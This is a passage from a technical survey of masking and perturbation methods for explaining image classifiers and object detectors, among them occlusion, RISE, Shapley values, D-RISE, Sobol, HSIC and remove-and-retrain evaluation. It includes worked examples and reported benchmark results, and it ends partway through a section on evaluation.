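Strictly, F(S) must not depend on the contents of the hidden parts. A grey fill meets this condition, but a blurred fill does not because its pixels still depend on the originals. Covert and colleagues therefore argue that blur-based methods do not fully remove the hidden parts.

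The main methods fit into the framework as follows. "Rest" means everything outside S, and λ and γ are weights.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | Constant colour | Class score | u(everything) − u(everything except one part) |
| RISE | Constant colour | Class score | Average of u over the sets that include the part |
| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | Class score | Set with the lowest u(rest) + λ × size |
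| Extremal perturbations | Blur | Class score | Set of a fixed size with the highest u(S) |
| FIDO | Generated content | Log-odds of the class | Set with the highest u(S) − λ × size |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | Blur or random colour | Class score | Set with the highest u(S) − γ × u(rest) − λ × size |
| L2X | Second network trained on masked inputs | Match with the original output | Set of a fixed size with the highest u(S) |

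Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary. Dropping the term for the features outside S from Dabkowski and Gal's objective gives FIDO's objective, and dropping u(S) instead gives the objective of meaningful perturbations. The table describes what each method aims to compute, but leaves out the soft masks, smoothness penalties and random sampling that make the computation practical.

### Three regions and eight scores

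Suppose a picture has regions A and B, each containing one of two equally clear seals, and a background region C. The score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible sets of visible regions, the empty set and C alone score 0, and the other six score 0.9.

Occlusion hides one region at a time. When A is hidden, B is still visible and the score stays at 0.9, so A gets an attribution of 0. B and C also get 0. These values are correct because the network doesn't need any one of the three regions when the other two are visible.

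RISE with even odds gives 0.9 to A and B and 0.675 to C, as in the earlier calculation for the seals. Each value is the expected score when that region is visible and each of the others has an even chance of being visible.

The smallest destroying region is A and B together, since the prediction holds unless both are removed. Either A or B alone is a smallest sufficient region.

All four results are correctly calculated from the same eight scores. They differ because they measure different things, and a mistake arises only when someone confuses one measure with another. For example, occlusion gives A a 0, but this does not mean that the network ignores A. Covert and colleagues also warn that methods that select a set of features may pick only one of several correlated features.

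Now suppose the network needs both A and B, so the score is 0.9 only when both are visible. The table compares the two cases. Its last row gives Shapley values, explained below.

| Summary | A or B is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (A, B, C) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| RISE (A, B, C) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.675 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.225 |
| Smallest destroying region | A with B | A alone or B alone |
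| Smallest sufficient region | A alone or B alone | A with B |
| Shapley values (A, B, C) | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0 |

The results of the two region searches are now reversed. A search for a small destroying region finds only A or only B, and does not show that the other matters just as much.

In both cases, RISE scores A and B exactly 0.225 higher than C. If software scales each map's colors so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red, the two maps will look identical, although one network needs just one of A and B, no matter which, and the other needs both. Two more forward passes can distinguish the networks. Hiding only A gives 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, and so does showing only A.

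### Averaging over every subset

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a picture, the method reveals the regions one at a time in a random order and credits each with the change in score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If either region alone is enough, A's credit is 0.9 when it appears before B and zero when it appears after, so its value is 0.45. If both are needed, A's credit is 0.9 only when it appears after B, and its value is again 0.45. Like RISE, Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases.

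Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the whole picture and the score of the empty one, which is 0.9 in this example. Interchangeable regions get equal values, and a region that never changes the score gets zero. When two scores are added together, each region's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores. No other rule has all four properties. This is the main reason Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete summary, though they add that people can find them hard to interpret.

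The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, is the average score with a region visible minus the average with it hidden, with every set equally likely. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE computes only the first average. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction to RISE subtracts the second, so it produces Banzhaf values when masks contain only 0s and 1s, with even odds of each. In both three-region cases, the Banzhaf values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0, the same as the Shapley values.

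LIME can produce several of these summaries. It fits a formula that predicts a score by adding a constant and a fixed number for each visible region. Covert and colleagues show that the result depends on how much weight the fit gives each set of visible regions. Counting only the whole picture and the pictures with one region missing gives the occlusion values, counting all sets equally gives Banzhaf values, and a third weighting gives Shapley values. With equal weights, the best fit is off by 0.225 on each of the eight scores in both three-region cases, because a formula of this kind cannot express "either" or "both".

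Computing exact Shapley values for a 7 by 7 grid would take about 563 trillion forward passes, so researchers estimate them from samples or train a network to predict them. Jethani and colleagues, who also developed REAL-X, introduced a network that estimates Shapley values in real time, using one pass per picture instead of thousands. The network needs training first, and its predictions can be wrong. CXPlain applies the same idea to occlusion. It computes the effect of removing each part of each training example, then trains a second network to predict those effects for new inputs.

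### New combinations

Because the three choices are separate, every unused combination is a possible new method. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations on three datasets, and 68 of them were new. In one test, the model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Across 256 people, RISE's summary differed most from the others, while Shapley and Banzhaf values were fairly close to each other. Part of RISE's difference probably comes from the constant it adds to every feature's value, since the comparison measured distances between values rather than rankings.

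In a test on handwritten digits, Covert and colleagues found that a removal method can work well with one summary but poorly with another. They trained a surrogate network to reproduce the classifier's output when some pixels are missing. Removing a single pixel from the surrogate's input had almost no effect, probably because nearby pixels carry much the same information, and the resulting map was mostly noise. Shapley values computed with the same surrogate gave a clear map of a 4, highlighting the gap at the top that distinguishes it from a 9. Replacing pixels with black cannot highlight that gap under any summary, because the pixels there are already black.

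### The cost of each method

These are the numbers of passes for one map with the settings described in earlier sections:

| Method | Passes per picture | Type of pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 64 pixels wide, stride 8 | 441 | Forward |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | Forward |
| Meaningful perturbations | 300 | Forward and backward |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | About 9,600 | Forward and backward |
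| Trained mask predictor | 1 | Forward, through the predictor |

A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so 300 gradient steps take roughly as much computation as 900 forward passes. The steps must also run one after another, unlike the passes for RISE or a sliding window.

RISE and the sliding window can produce a map for a second class from the same passes, but optimized masks need a new search for each class, so their totals for two classes are 600 and about 19,200. The count of one pass for a mask predictor excludes its training.

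Only the sliding window computes its summary in full. On a 7 by 7 grid, hiding each cell in turn takes 49 passes, plus one for the whole picture. An exact RISE map would need a pass for each of the 563 trillion possible masks. Finding the best five cells by trying every combination would take 1,906,884 passes, and finding the best 20 about 28 trillion. RISE gets closer to its exact answer as it uses more masks, but an optimized mask may not improve with more steps.

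### The 2026 taxonomy

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends the comparison to methods that hide no features, such as gradient methods. It describes a method by five choices: what counts as an absent feature, which reference input to use, which path to take from the reference to the input, how to draw the perturbations, and how to pass the score back through the network's layers. The last choice does not apply to masking.

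The taxonomy then lists which mathematical properties each method has. One is completeness, which requires the values on a map to add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference. Occlusion and RISE both lack it. In the three-region example, the values should total 0.9 both when either region is enough and when both are needed. The occlusion values total 0 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and the RISE values total 2.475 in the first and 1.125 in the second.

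Some entries are open to dispute. According to the taxonomy, RISE gives 0 to an irrelevant feature under certain conditions, but region C is irrelevant and gets 0.675 however many masks RISE uses. The taxonomy also describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single set, which is unbiased if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. If "unbiased" refers to the Shapley value, the example contradicts this, because occlusion gives A either 0 or 0.9 and never its Shapley value of 0.45, whether or not the regions' contents are independent.

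A small example in the taxonomy shows how attributions depend on the reference. The model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. The correct attribution splits the credit equally if both inputs are 0 in the reference, but gives it all to the second input if the first is already 1 there.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from cases like this that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is good advice for comparing two unexplained heat maps, but it is too strict as a general rule. Occlusion and RISE use different sets of masks, yet comparing their results can still reveal something about the network. For example, if hiding only A doesn't change the score, but the average score across RISE's masks is higher when A is visible, then some other part of the picture can replace A.

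The taxonomy also proposes a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution, including the exact output, the size of the features, the reference, the sampling method, the number of samples, the random seed and any known weaknesses. For RISE, that would mean stating whether the target is a raw score or a probability, and giving the grid, the fill, the chance of keeping a cell and the number of masks. Many of the conflicting results for RISE and extremal perturbations would be easier to interpret with this information. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and the taxonomy does not rank methods by performance. Its literature search ended in April 2025, before PhaseWin and TRACE were published.

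### Choices that depend on the purpose

Users can't rely on either framework to decide which question they should ask. One user might want to know whether the background alone is sufficient for a classifier to work, while another might need occlusion to check whether a sticker over one part of a road sign would change the classifier's answer.

The right way to remove features also depends on the purpose. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of data, only one way is consistent with the rules of probability: averaging the output over everything the hidden parts could contain, given the visible ones. But suppose a network uses only A, and A and B are rare but always appear together. If A is hidden and B is visible, the average includes only pictures that contain A, so the output stays high. The output then follows the pattern in which either region is enough, and B gets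 as much credit as A although the network never uses it. This credit correctly reflects the information in the picture but is misleading about how the network works. With a constant fill, B gets no credit. Covert and colleagues accept that people who want to understand the network's mechanism may prefer another way of removing features.

Both frameworks also assume that the input has already been divided into regions. When either A or B alone is enough for the prediction, occlusion gives each a score of 0, but a window large enough to cover both gives the combined region a score of 0.9. The mathematics doesn't determine whether two seals should count as one region or two.

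## Sampling methods after RISE

RISE runs a classifier thousands of times to explain one class score. Later methods apply random masks to other kinds of output, or are designed to produce a good map with fewer forward passes. Most of the claimed savings are measured against RISE with 8,000 masks. The original RISE experiments used that number for ResNet50 but only 4,000 for VGG16.

### D-RISE and object detectors

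An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. Hiding part of the picture may move a box, change its label or remove it, so there is no single class score to record. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) present D-RISE, a method that combines these effects in one similarity score.

A detector produces many proposals before it settles on its final boxes. Each proposal has a box L, a list of class probabilities P and, in some detectors, an objectness score O, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any kind. D-RISE compares the detection we want to explain, t, with a proposal j:

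s(t, j) = overlap(L_t, L_j) × cosine(P_t, P_j) × O_j

The overlap is the shared area divided by the total area, as in localisation error. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions. The three factors are multiplied, so a low value for any of them makes the score low.

Suppose the detection is a dog in a box of 100 by 100 pixels. For one masked picture, the closest proposal lies 30 pixels to the side, so the overlap is 0.54. Its probabilities are 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, which gives a cosine of 0.97, and its objectness is 0.9. The similarity is 0.54 × 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.47.

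D-RISE then works much like RISE:

1. Draw 5,000 random masks on a 16 by 16 grid, keeping each cell with probability 1/2.
2. Run the detector on each masked picture and find the proposal most similar to the target.
3. Use that similarity as the mask's weight, and add up the weighted masks.

One set of passes gives a map for every detection in the image. On a V100 graphics card, processing 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in one stage, and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, which uses two. A finer grid of 30 by 30 cells gave speckled maps because it needs more masks.

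On COCO images, the highest point of D-RISE's map fell inside the object's box for 96.6% of YOLOv3's detections, against 73.0% for gradient maps and 52.3% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE also had the best insertion score (0.562, against 0.456 and 0.405), but its deletion score was only slightly better than the gradient's (0.044 against 0.046). The comparison favours D-RISE because the other two methods explained only the class probability, while the insertion and deletion tests measured the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to weight its masks.

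The target can be any box and label, including an object the detector missed. For an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the detector had responded to them. Gradient methods have no output to start from here.

Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps for each class to look for general patterns in the detector's behaviour. The average map for sinks was bright above the bounding box, where the tap is. The annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector used it to find sinks.

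In a stronger test, the researchers planted a bias by putting a dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then training YOLOv3 on the altered pictures. On ordinary pictures, its average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. Moving the dot inside the box made the predicted box narrower. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner, which could have alerted someone who did not know about the dots.

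*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a case in which a detector drew two boxes on a scan with only one nodule. Of the methods tested, only D-RISE explained the correct box and the false one separately.

### Sobol indices and shares of variance

RISE averages the scores of the masks that show a region. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the variation in the score each region causes. Engineers and physicists have long used these indices to measure how much each input of a simulation contributes to the variation in its output.

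Let f be the target score under a random mask and m_i the mask value of region i. The first-order index measures what the region does by itself:

S_i = variance of (average of f for each value of m_i) / variance of f

The total index also includes every interaction between the region and others:

T_i = average of (variance of f when only m_i changes) / variance of f

In the earlier example with three regions, A and B each contain a seal, C is background, and the score is 0.9 if either seal is visible. With each region visible half the time, the variance of the score is 0.152. The average score is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.45 when it is hidden, which gives a variance of 0.051, so A's first-order index is 1/3. If B is visible, changing A has no effect, so the variance is 0. If B is hidden, changing A moves the score between 0 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.2025. These two variances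 average 0.101, so A's total index is 2/3. B has the same indices as A, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction.

C gets 0 on both indices, whereas RISE gives it 0.675. But if the network needs both seals, A and B each still get 1/3 on one index and 2/3 on the other. The gap between the indices shows that the seals interact, but not whether the network needs both or either one is enough.

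To estimate the total index, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of N masks. For each region i, they copy the first set and replace only the values for region i with those from the second set. Then

T_i ≈ average of (f(original mask) − f(altered mask))² / (2 × variance of f)

The masks can take any value from 0 to 1 and come from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws. With d regions, estimating both indices takes N × (d + 2) forward passes. An 11 by 11 grid has 121 regions, so with N = 32 the estimate takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 passes.

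That is about half of the 8,000 passes Fel and colleagues gave RISE for every network. On ResNet50, a map took 6.4 seconds, compared with 13.2 for RISE. The original RISE paper used only 4,000 masks for VGG16, so the number of passes for that network is almost the same.

Sobol had better deletion scores than RISE on all four networks tested (0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2, for example) and did slightly better in the pointing game. But its insertion scores were much worse (0.370 against 0.546 on the same network). Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it tests the network on nearly empty pictures, far from the original.

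A test of Sobol with smaller samples comes closer to comparing the two methods at equal quality. On ResNet50V2, Sobol had a deletion score of 0.123 with 1,968 passes, still better than RISE with 8,000. With 492 passes it scored 0.151, clearly worse. Sobol therefore matched RISE on deletion with about a quarter of the passes, but this result doesn't show how they compare on insertion. The first-order index alone scored 0.170, which suggests that interactions matter.

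Variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it. A signed version hides each region once and takes the sign from the change in score. Adding the sign raised VGG16's pointing accuracy on VOC from 87.7% to 89.8% but lowered ResNet50's from 89.6% to 86.7%.

Masks that hide half of the input also work poorly for some inputs. On film reviews classified by BERT, a language model, removing one word at a time gave a better deletion score than signed Sobol (0.531 against 0.598). When the masks removed only 5% of the words, signed Sobol's score improved to 0.527.

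### HSIC and statistical dependence

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, measure how strongly the score depends on whether a region is visible. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and estimate it from p masked pictures as

HSIC_i ≈ trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

K and L are tables with a row and a column for each masked picture. Each entry of K shows whether region i had the same state, visible or hidden, in a pair of pictures. The matching entry of L shows how similar the pair's scores were, using a bell-shaped function of their difference. Multiplying by H subtracts the row and column averages. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. It is large if pictures in which the region has the same state also tend to have similar scores.

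For example, suppose a region is visible in the first two of four masks. For simplicity, the similarity of two scores is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, every entry in both centred tables is 1/2 or −1/2, with matching signs. The 16 products add up to 4, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the products cancel and HSIC is 0.

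With masks of 0s and 1s, HSIC in effect compares the whole distribution of scores when a region is visible with that when it is hidden. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction to RISE compares only the two averages. HSIC also gives irrelevant regions a value near 0 and, like Sobol indices, doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score.

HSIC needs fewer passes than Sobol because the same p masks serve every region. Novello and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid and tested 764 and 1,536 masks. The scores below are averages over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and the times are for ResNet50:

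| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.106 | 0.485 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.109 | 0.313 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.100 | 0.387 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.099 | 0.395 | 1.7 |

The smaller version of HSIC was nearly nine times as fast as RISE. RISE probably used 8,000 masks, since its insertion scores for three of the networks are within 0.001 of those Fel and colleagues reported for 8,000. Compared with RISE using 4,000 masks, HSIC would be four to five times as fast. The quality results were again mixed, with HSIC better on deletion and RISE better on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE scores better on insertion because its maps are more spread out. In this comparison, RISE also beat Sobol on deletion for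 ResNet50 and VGG16, the reverse of what Fel and colleagues had found.

For object detection, Novello and colleagues explained YOLOv4's detections in 1,000 COCO images, using the D-RISE similarity as the score. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, while D-RISE took 155 seconds with 5,000 masks. HSIC scored better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634) and worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074). In one image, the detector labelled a zebra as a cat. HSIC highlighted a real cat in the corner, which D-RISE missed even with many masks and several grid sizes.

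HSIC for single regions can miss a pure interaction. Suppose the score is high only when exactly one of two regions is visible. Knowing the state of one region then reveals nothing about the score, so both get 0, although each has a total Sobol index of 1. Novello and colleagues therefore also compute HSIC for pairs:

interaction of i and j = HSIC_(i and j together) − HSIC_i − HSIC_j

Novello and colleagues chose the function that compares mask states so that subtracting two regions' individual scores from their joint score leaves only their interaction. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of regions, and testing them all needs no extra forward passes. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. However, they selected pictures with clear interactions, and the largest of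 1,176 noisy estimates will tend to be too high by chance.

### Masks that adapt to the picture

RISE needs a grid size before it starts, and it spends as many masks on an empty sky as on a face. Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, starts with large windows and uses smaller ones only where the large ones had an effect. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, describe the procedure, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels works as follows:

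1. Divide the picture into an 8 by 8 grid. Slide a window of 2 by 2 cells across it, one cell at a time, filling the window with its own average colour.
2. Add any drop in the target score to the map under that window. Ignore increases.
3. Find the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values. Halve the cell size, and test only the windows that contain a value at or above the midpoint.
4. Repeat once more, so that the windows shrink from 56 pixels to 28 and then to 14.

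HiPe would need 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 passes to test every window, but it needs fewer because it skips unimportant areas. It uses no random masks, so running it twice gives the same map.

On ResNet50 and COCO, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per map, while Facebook's implementation of RISE took 25.9 seconds at its default setting of 8,000 masks. HiPe did better on insertion (0.68 against 0.65), but worse on deletion (0.43 against 0.40) and in the pointing game (54.6% against 55.6%). On VOC the pointing gap was wider, at 85.6% against 88.9%. The pointing scores for RISE came from its original paper, not from the run that Cooper and colleagues timed.

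HiPe is faster because it hides one place at a time instead of testing combinations. As a result, two equally clear seals leave the map blank unless one window covers both. In that case, the midpoint rule doesn't reduce the number of windows tested, because every value equals the midpoint and HiPe tests all 1,235. The rule can also drop a second object whose effect is less than half that of the first.

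TRACE, the 2026 method for finding a mask of fixed size, adapts the random draws themselves. After each round, Gu and colleagues compute a new target probability for each region:

target = (1 − λ) × (share of the best masks that contain the region) + λ × k/n

Here k is the number of regions a mask keeps, n is the number of regions in the image, and λ is a small weight. The second term lets a region missing from the best masks return. These masks would distort RISE's average, which relies on every region being visible equally often, but TRACE returns the best mask instead of an average. TRACE's budget does not grow with the number of regions.

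### Dropping tokens instead of painting pixels

A vision transformer can process a picture with some of its tokens missing, so a sampling method for transformers doesn't need a fill. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, use this in a method called TIS:

1. Run the transformer on the whole picture and collect the activations from every layer. Each activation channel gives one value for each of the 196 tokens.
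2. Group similar channels into 1,024 clusters and average each cluster.
3. Turn each average into a mask by keeping the 98 tokens with the highest values.
4. Run the transformer on those 98 tokens alone, after it has added their positions, and record the target score.
5. For each token, average the scores of the masks that kept it.

The last step of TIS divides each token's score by the number of times the token was visible, which removes one of RISE's sources of error. TIS bases its masks on patterns in the network's activations, so it needs fewer masks than RISE, but it is not a black-box method because it needs access to those activations.

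Englebert and colleagues compared TIS with RISE, which used 4,000 masks, on 5,000 ImageNet images. For a standard vision transformer, with average colour as the fill in the tests, TIS was better on insertion (0.52 against 0.46), deletion (0.10 against 0.16) and the pointing game (82.3% against 75.3%). TIS used about a quarter as many passes, and each pass processed half as many tokens, so the network did roughly an eighth of the computation, not counting the clustering. Englebert and colleagues did not report running times.

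When the researchers changed a picture slightly, RISE's maps changed much less than those of TIS (0.009 against 0.156 on a measure of the largest change).

When the network misclassifies an image, a map based on probabilities can highlight the background instead of the object for the correct class. In one of their examples, the network gave a photograph of a kite, a bird of prey, a probability of 0.998 for "bald eagle" and 0.0004 for "kite". The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, but the map for "kite" highlighted the background. This happens because hiding the bird lowers the score for "bald eagle", which leaves more probability for other classes. When raw scores were used instead, the map for "kite" highlighted the bird, but the maps became less specific to one class.

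*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) uses a greedy search instead of sampling. Its method, Token Insight, repeatedly removes the token whose absence lowers the network's confidence most. Finding the first ten of 196 tokens takes 196 + 195 + ... + 187 = 1,915 passes, more than TIS needs for a whole map. But the search measures each token's effect given the tokens already removed, so after removing one of two seals, it can find the other.

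### Explaining an embedding

Some networks have no classes and instead output an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the picture. Random masks still work if we define a suitable score, such as the cosine between the embeddings of the masked and whole pictures. Regions then get high values if showing them keeps the embedding similar. If the masked picture has the embedding (3, 4) and the whole picture has (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

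Such a map shows which regions shaped the description in general, but not which class a region supports. The similarity between the image's embedding and a caption's embedding is a more specific score to explain. CLIP classifies images by comparing these embeddings, so the PhaseWin and TRACE maps for CLIP already explain a score of this type.

### Detection and pathology in 2025 and 2026

Interest in explaining object detectors has grown quickly. For *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) searched Google Scholar for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection" and found 1,070 articles from 2022, 3,680 from 2024 and 1,880 from the first five months of 2025, though these counts include articles that merely mention both terms. They still describe research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with work on classifiers, and D-RISE is one of the main methods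 they review. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compares D-RISE in industrial applications with LIME, RISE and D-MFPP, which is adapted from another masking method for classifiers.

D-RISE needed 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3, so explaining 1,000 pictures would take more than 19 hours on one graphics card. HSIC needed 34 seconds per picture for YOLOv4, which would take about nine and a half hours. Both are fast enough for studying a detector's mistakes afterwards, but too slow for explaining its output on live video.

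Pathology images are scans of whole microscope slides and can contain billions of pixels, so running a network thousands of times per slide takes a lot of computation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* points out that masking still works on commercial products with inaccessible internals. It also gives occlusion as an example of a way to check maps from other methods. If Grad-CAM highlights a tumour, covering that area should weaken the prediction.

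Many slide classifiers work in two stages, which could greatly reduce the computation needed for masking. A first network turns each small patch of the slide into features, and a second combines the features into a diagnosis. If the second network accepts any number of patches, we can compute the features once and leave out those of the hidden patches for each mask, as TIS does with tokens. For a slide with 10,000 patches and 4,000 masks, the first network would then process 10,000 patches instead of up to 40 million. Leaving patches out also avoids adding blank squares to the tissue image.

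## Testing attribution maps by further masking

Researchers mostly compare masking methods by deletion and insertion scores, which they compute by running the network on more masked pictures. If unnatural pictures cause an error in a map, that error can therefore also improve the map's score.

In the French horn example, a grey square may have lowered the score partly because it looked like a notebook. If a deletion test paints the same area grey, the score will fall just as the occlusion map predicts. The map will then do well on the test, even though the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from hiding the horn.

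A map can even score well by ranking the wrong pixels first. In the freight car picture, greying out pieces of the background lowered the car's probability far more than covering part of the car did, so a map that ranked those pieces first would get an excellent deletion score.

This circularity does little harm if a map is only meant to predict how the network responds to a particular fill, because a deletion test measures that response. It matters much more if people want to know what the network relies on in an ordinary picture.

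Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image and filled deleted pixels with a constant colour. The blurred start reduces misleading outlines, such as an oval that looks like a balloon, and it gave every method a higher score. They did not use blur for deletion because they wanted "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and blurring small areas did not fool it. But fooling a classifier is not the same as removing the evidence it uses. The constant colour may also favour RISE, which hides pixels with a constant colour when it makes its maps. Grad-CAM hides no pixels, so the choice of fill cannot shape its maps.

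Changing the fill can reorder the methods. Jia, Zhao and Li, in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, which are grids of 64 by 64 pixels that show the working and faulty chips on a silicon wafer. They paired each network with a method suited to its structure. Three of the networks keep a grid of features to the end, so they used Grad-CAM. For ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention patterns of all the layers. These are the deletion scores with two fills (lower is better):

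| Network and method | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout had by far the best score with zeros and nearly the worst with blur. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. Zeros suit wafer maps better than photographs, because zero is also the value of the empty area around the wafer. But zeros in the middle of a wafer can create patterns unlike those in the training data.

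### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to take mask artifacts out of the test by training new networks on masked pictures. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
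3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Do this five times for each share of pixels and average the results.

A better map should cause a larger fall in accuracy, because it removes the pixels that carry the most information about the class.

Replacing pixels at random shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 had 76.68% accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on images modified in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

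They also made artificial data with 16 numbers per example, of which only four were informative, and ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless numbers, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless numbers had been removed.

On ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs, and a collection of food photographs, maps from three common gradient methods did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random.

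Hooker and colleagues did not test any masking methods, and the computation would have been a serious obstacle. The test requires a map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. At 16 seconds per map, RISE would take almost eight months on one machine.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same test on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, with extremal perturbations among the methods. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than a method called InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. Masking with a smooth map removes whole patches, while masking with a speckled one leaves pixels between the gaps, from which a network can probably infer much of the missing content.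 Extremal masks are smooth by design, so their good result does not show that they found the pixels the original network used.

Retraining also replaces the network that the map was meant to explain. Suppose every picture of seals shows two equally clear seals, and the original network relies only on the left one. A correct map marks the left seal. Once that seal is removed from the pictures, a new network can learn to use the one on the right, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a bad score.

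Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is reasonable, because if the original network had needed only the remaining pixels, a new one could probably have learned to classify from them too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, since the removed pixels may have been either useless or replaceable. Partly for this reason, they remove increasing shares of the pixels, hoping to see a sudden drop once the last copy of the evidence is gone.

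### Information in the shape of the mask

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Masking with a good map replaces the object with a grey hole on the same side, so the retrained network can answer correctly from the hole. Accuracy does not fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

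Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much masks alone reveal about an image's class. They used eight gradient-based methods to make masks for CIFAR-10 images, then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from only the black-and-white masks. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given whole images.

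They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, the quantity that L2X is designed to maximize. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after removal and filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C, given M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C, given x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled picture is known. With a constant fill, the mask is easy to identify from the picture, so the third term is almost zero and too small to cancel the second. A small network trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no mistakes.

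Rong and colleagues therefore use a fill that is harder to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at its corners each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the corner neighbours 90, the pixel gets 80 + 30 = 110. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising the exact averages.

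To see whether this made the test more consistent, they ranked the eight methods under different versions of it. Removing the most important pixels first should favour roughly the same methods as removing the least important first. The table gives the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

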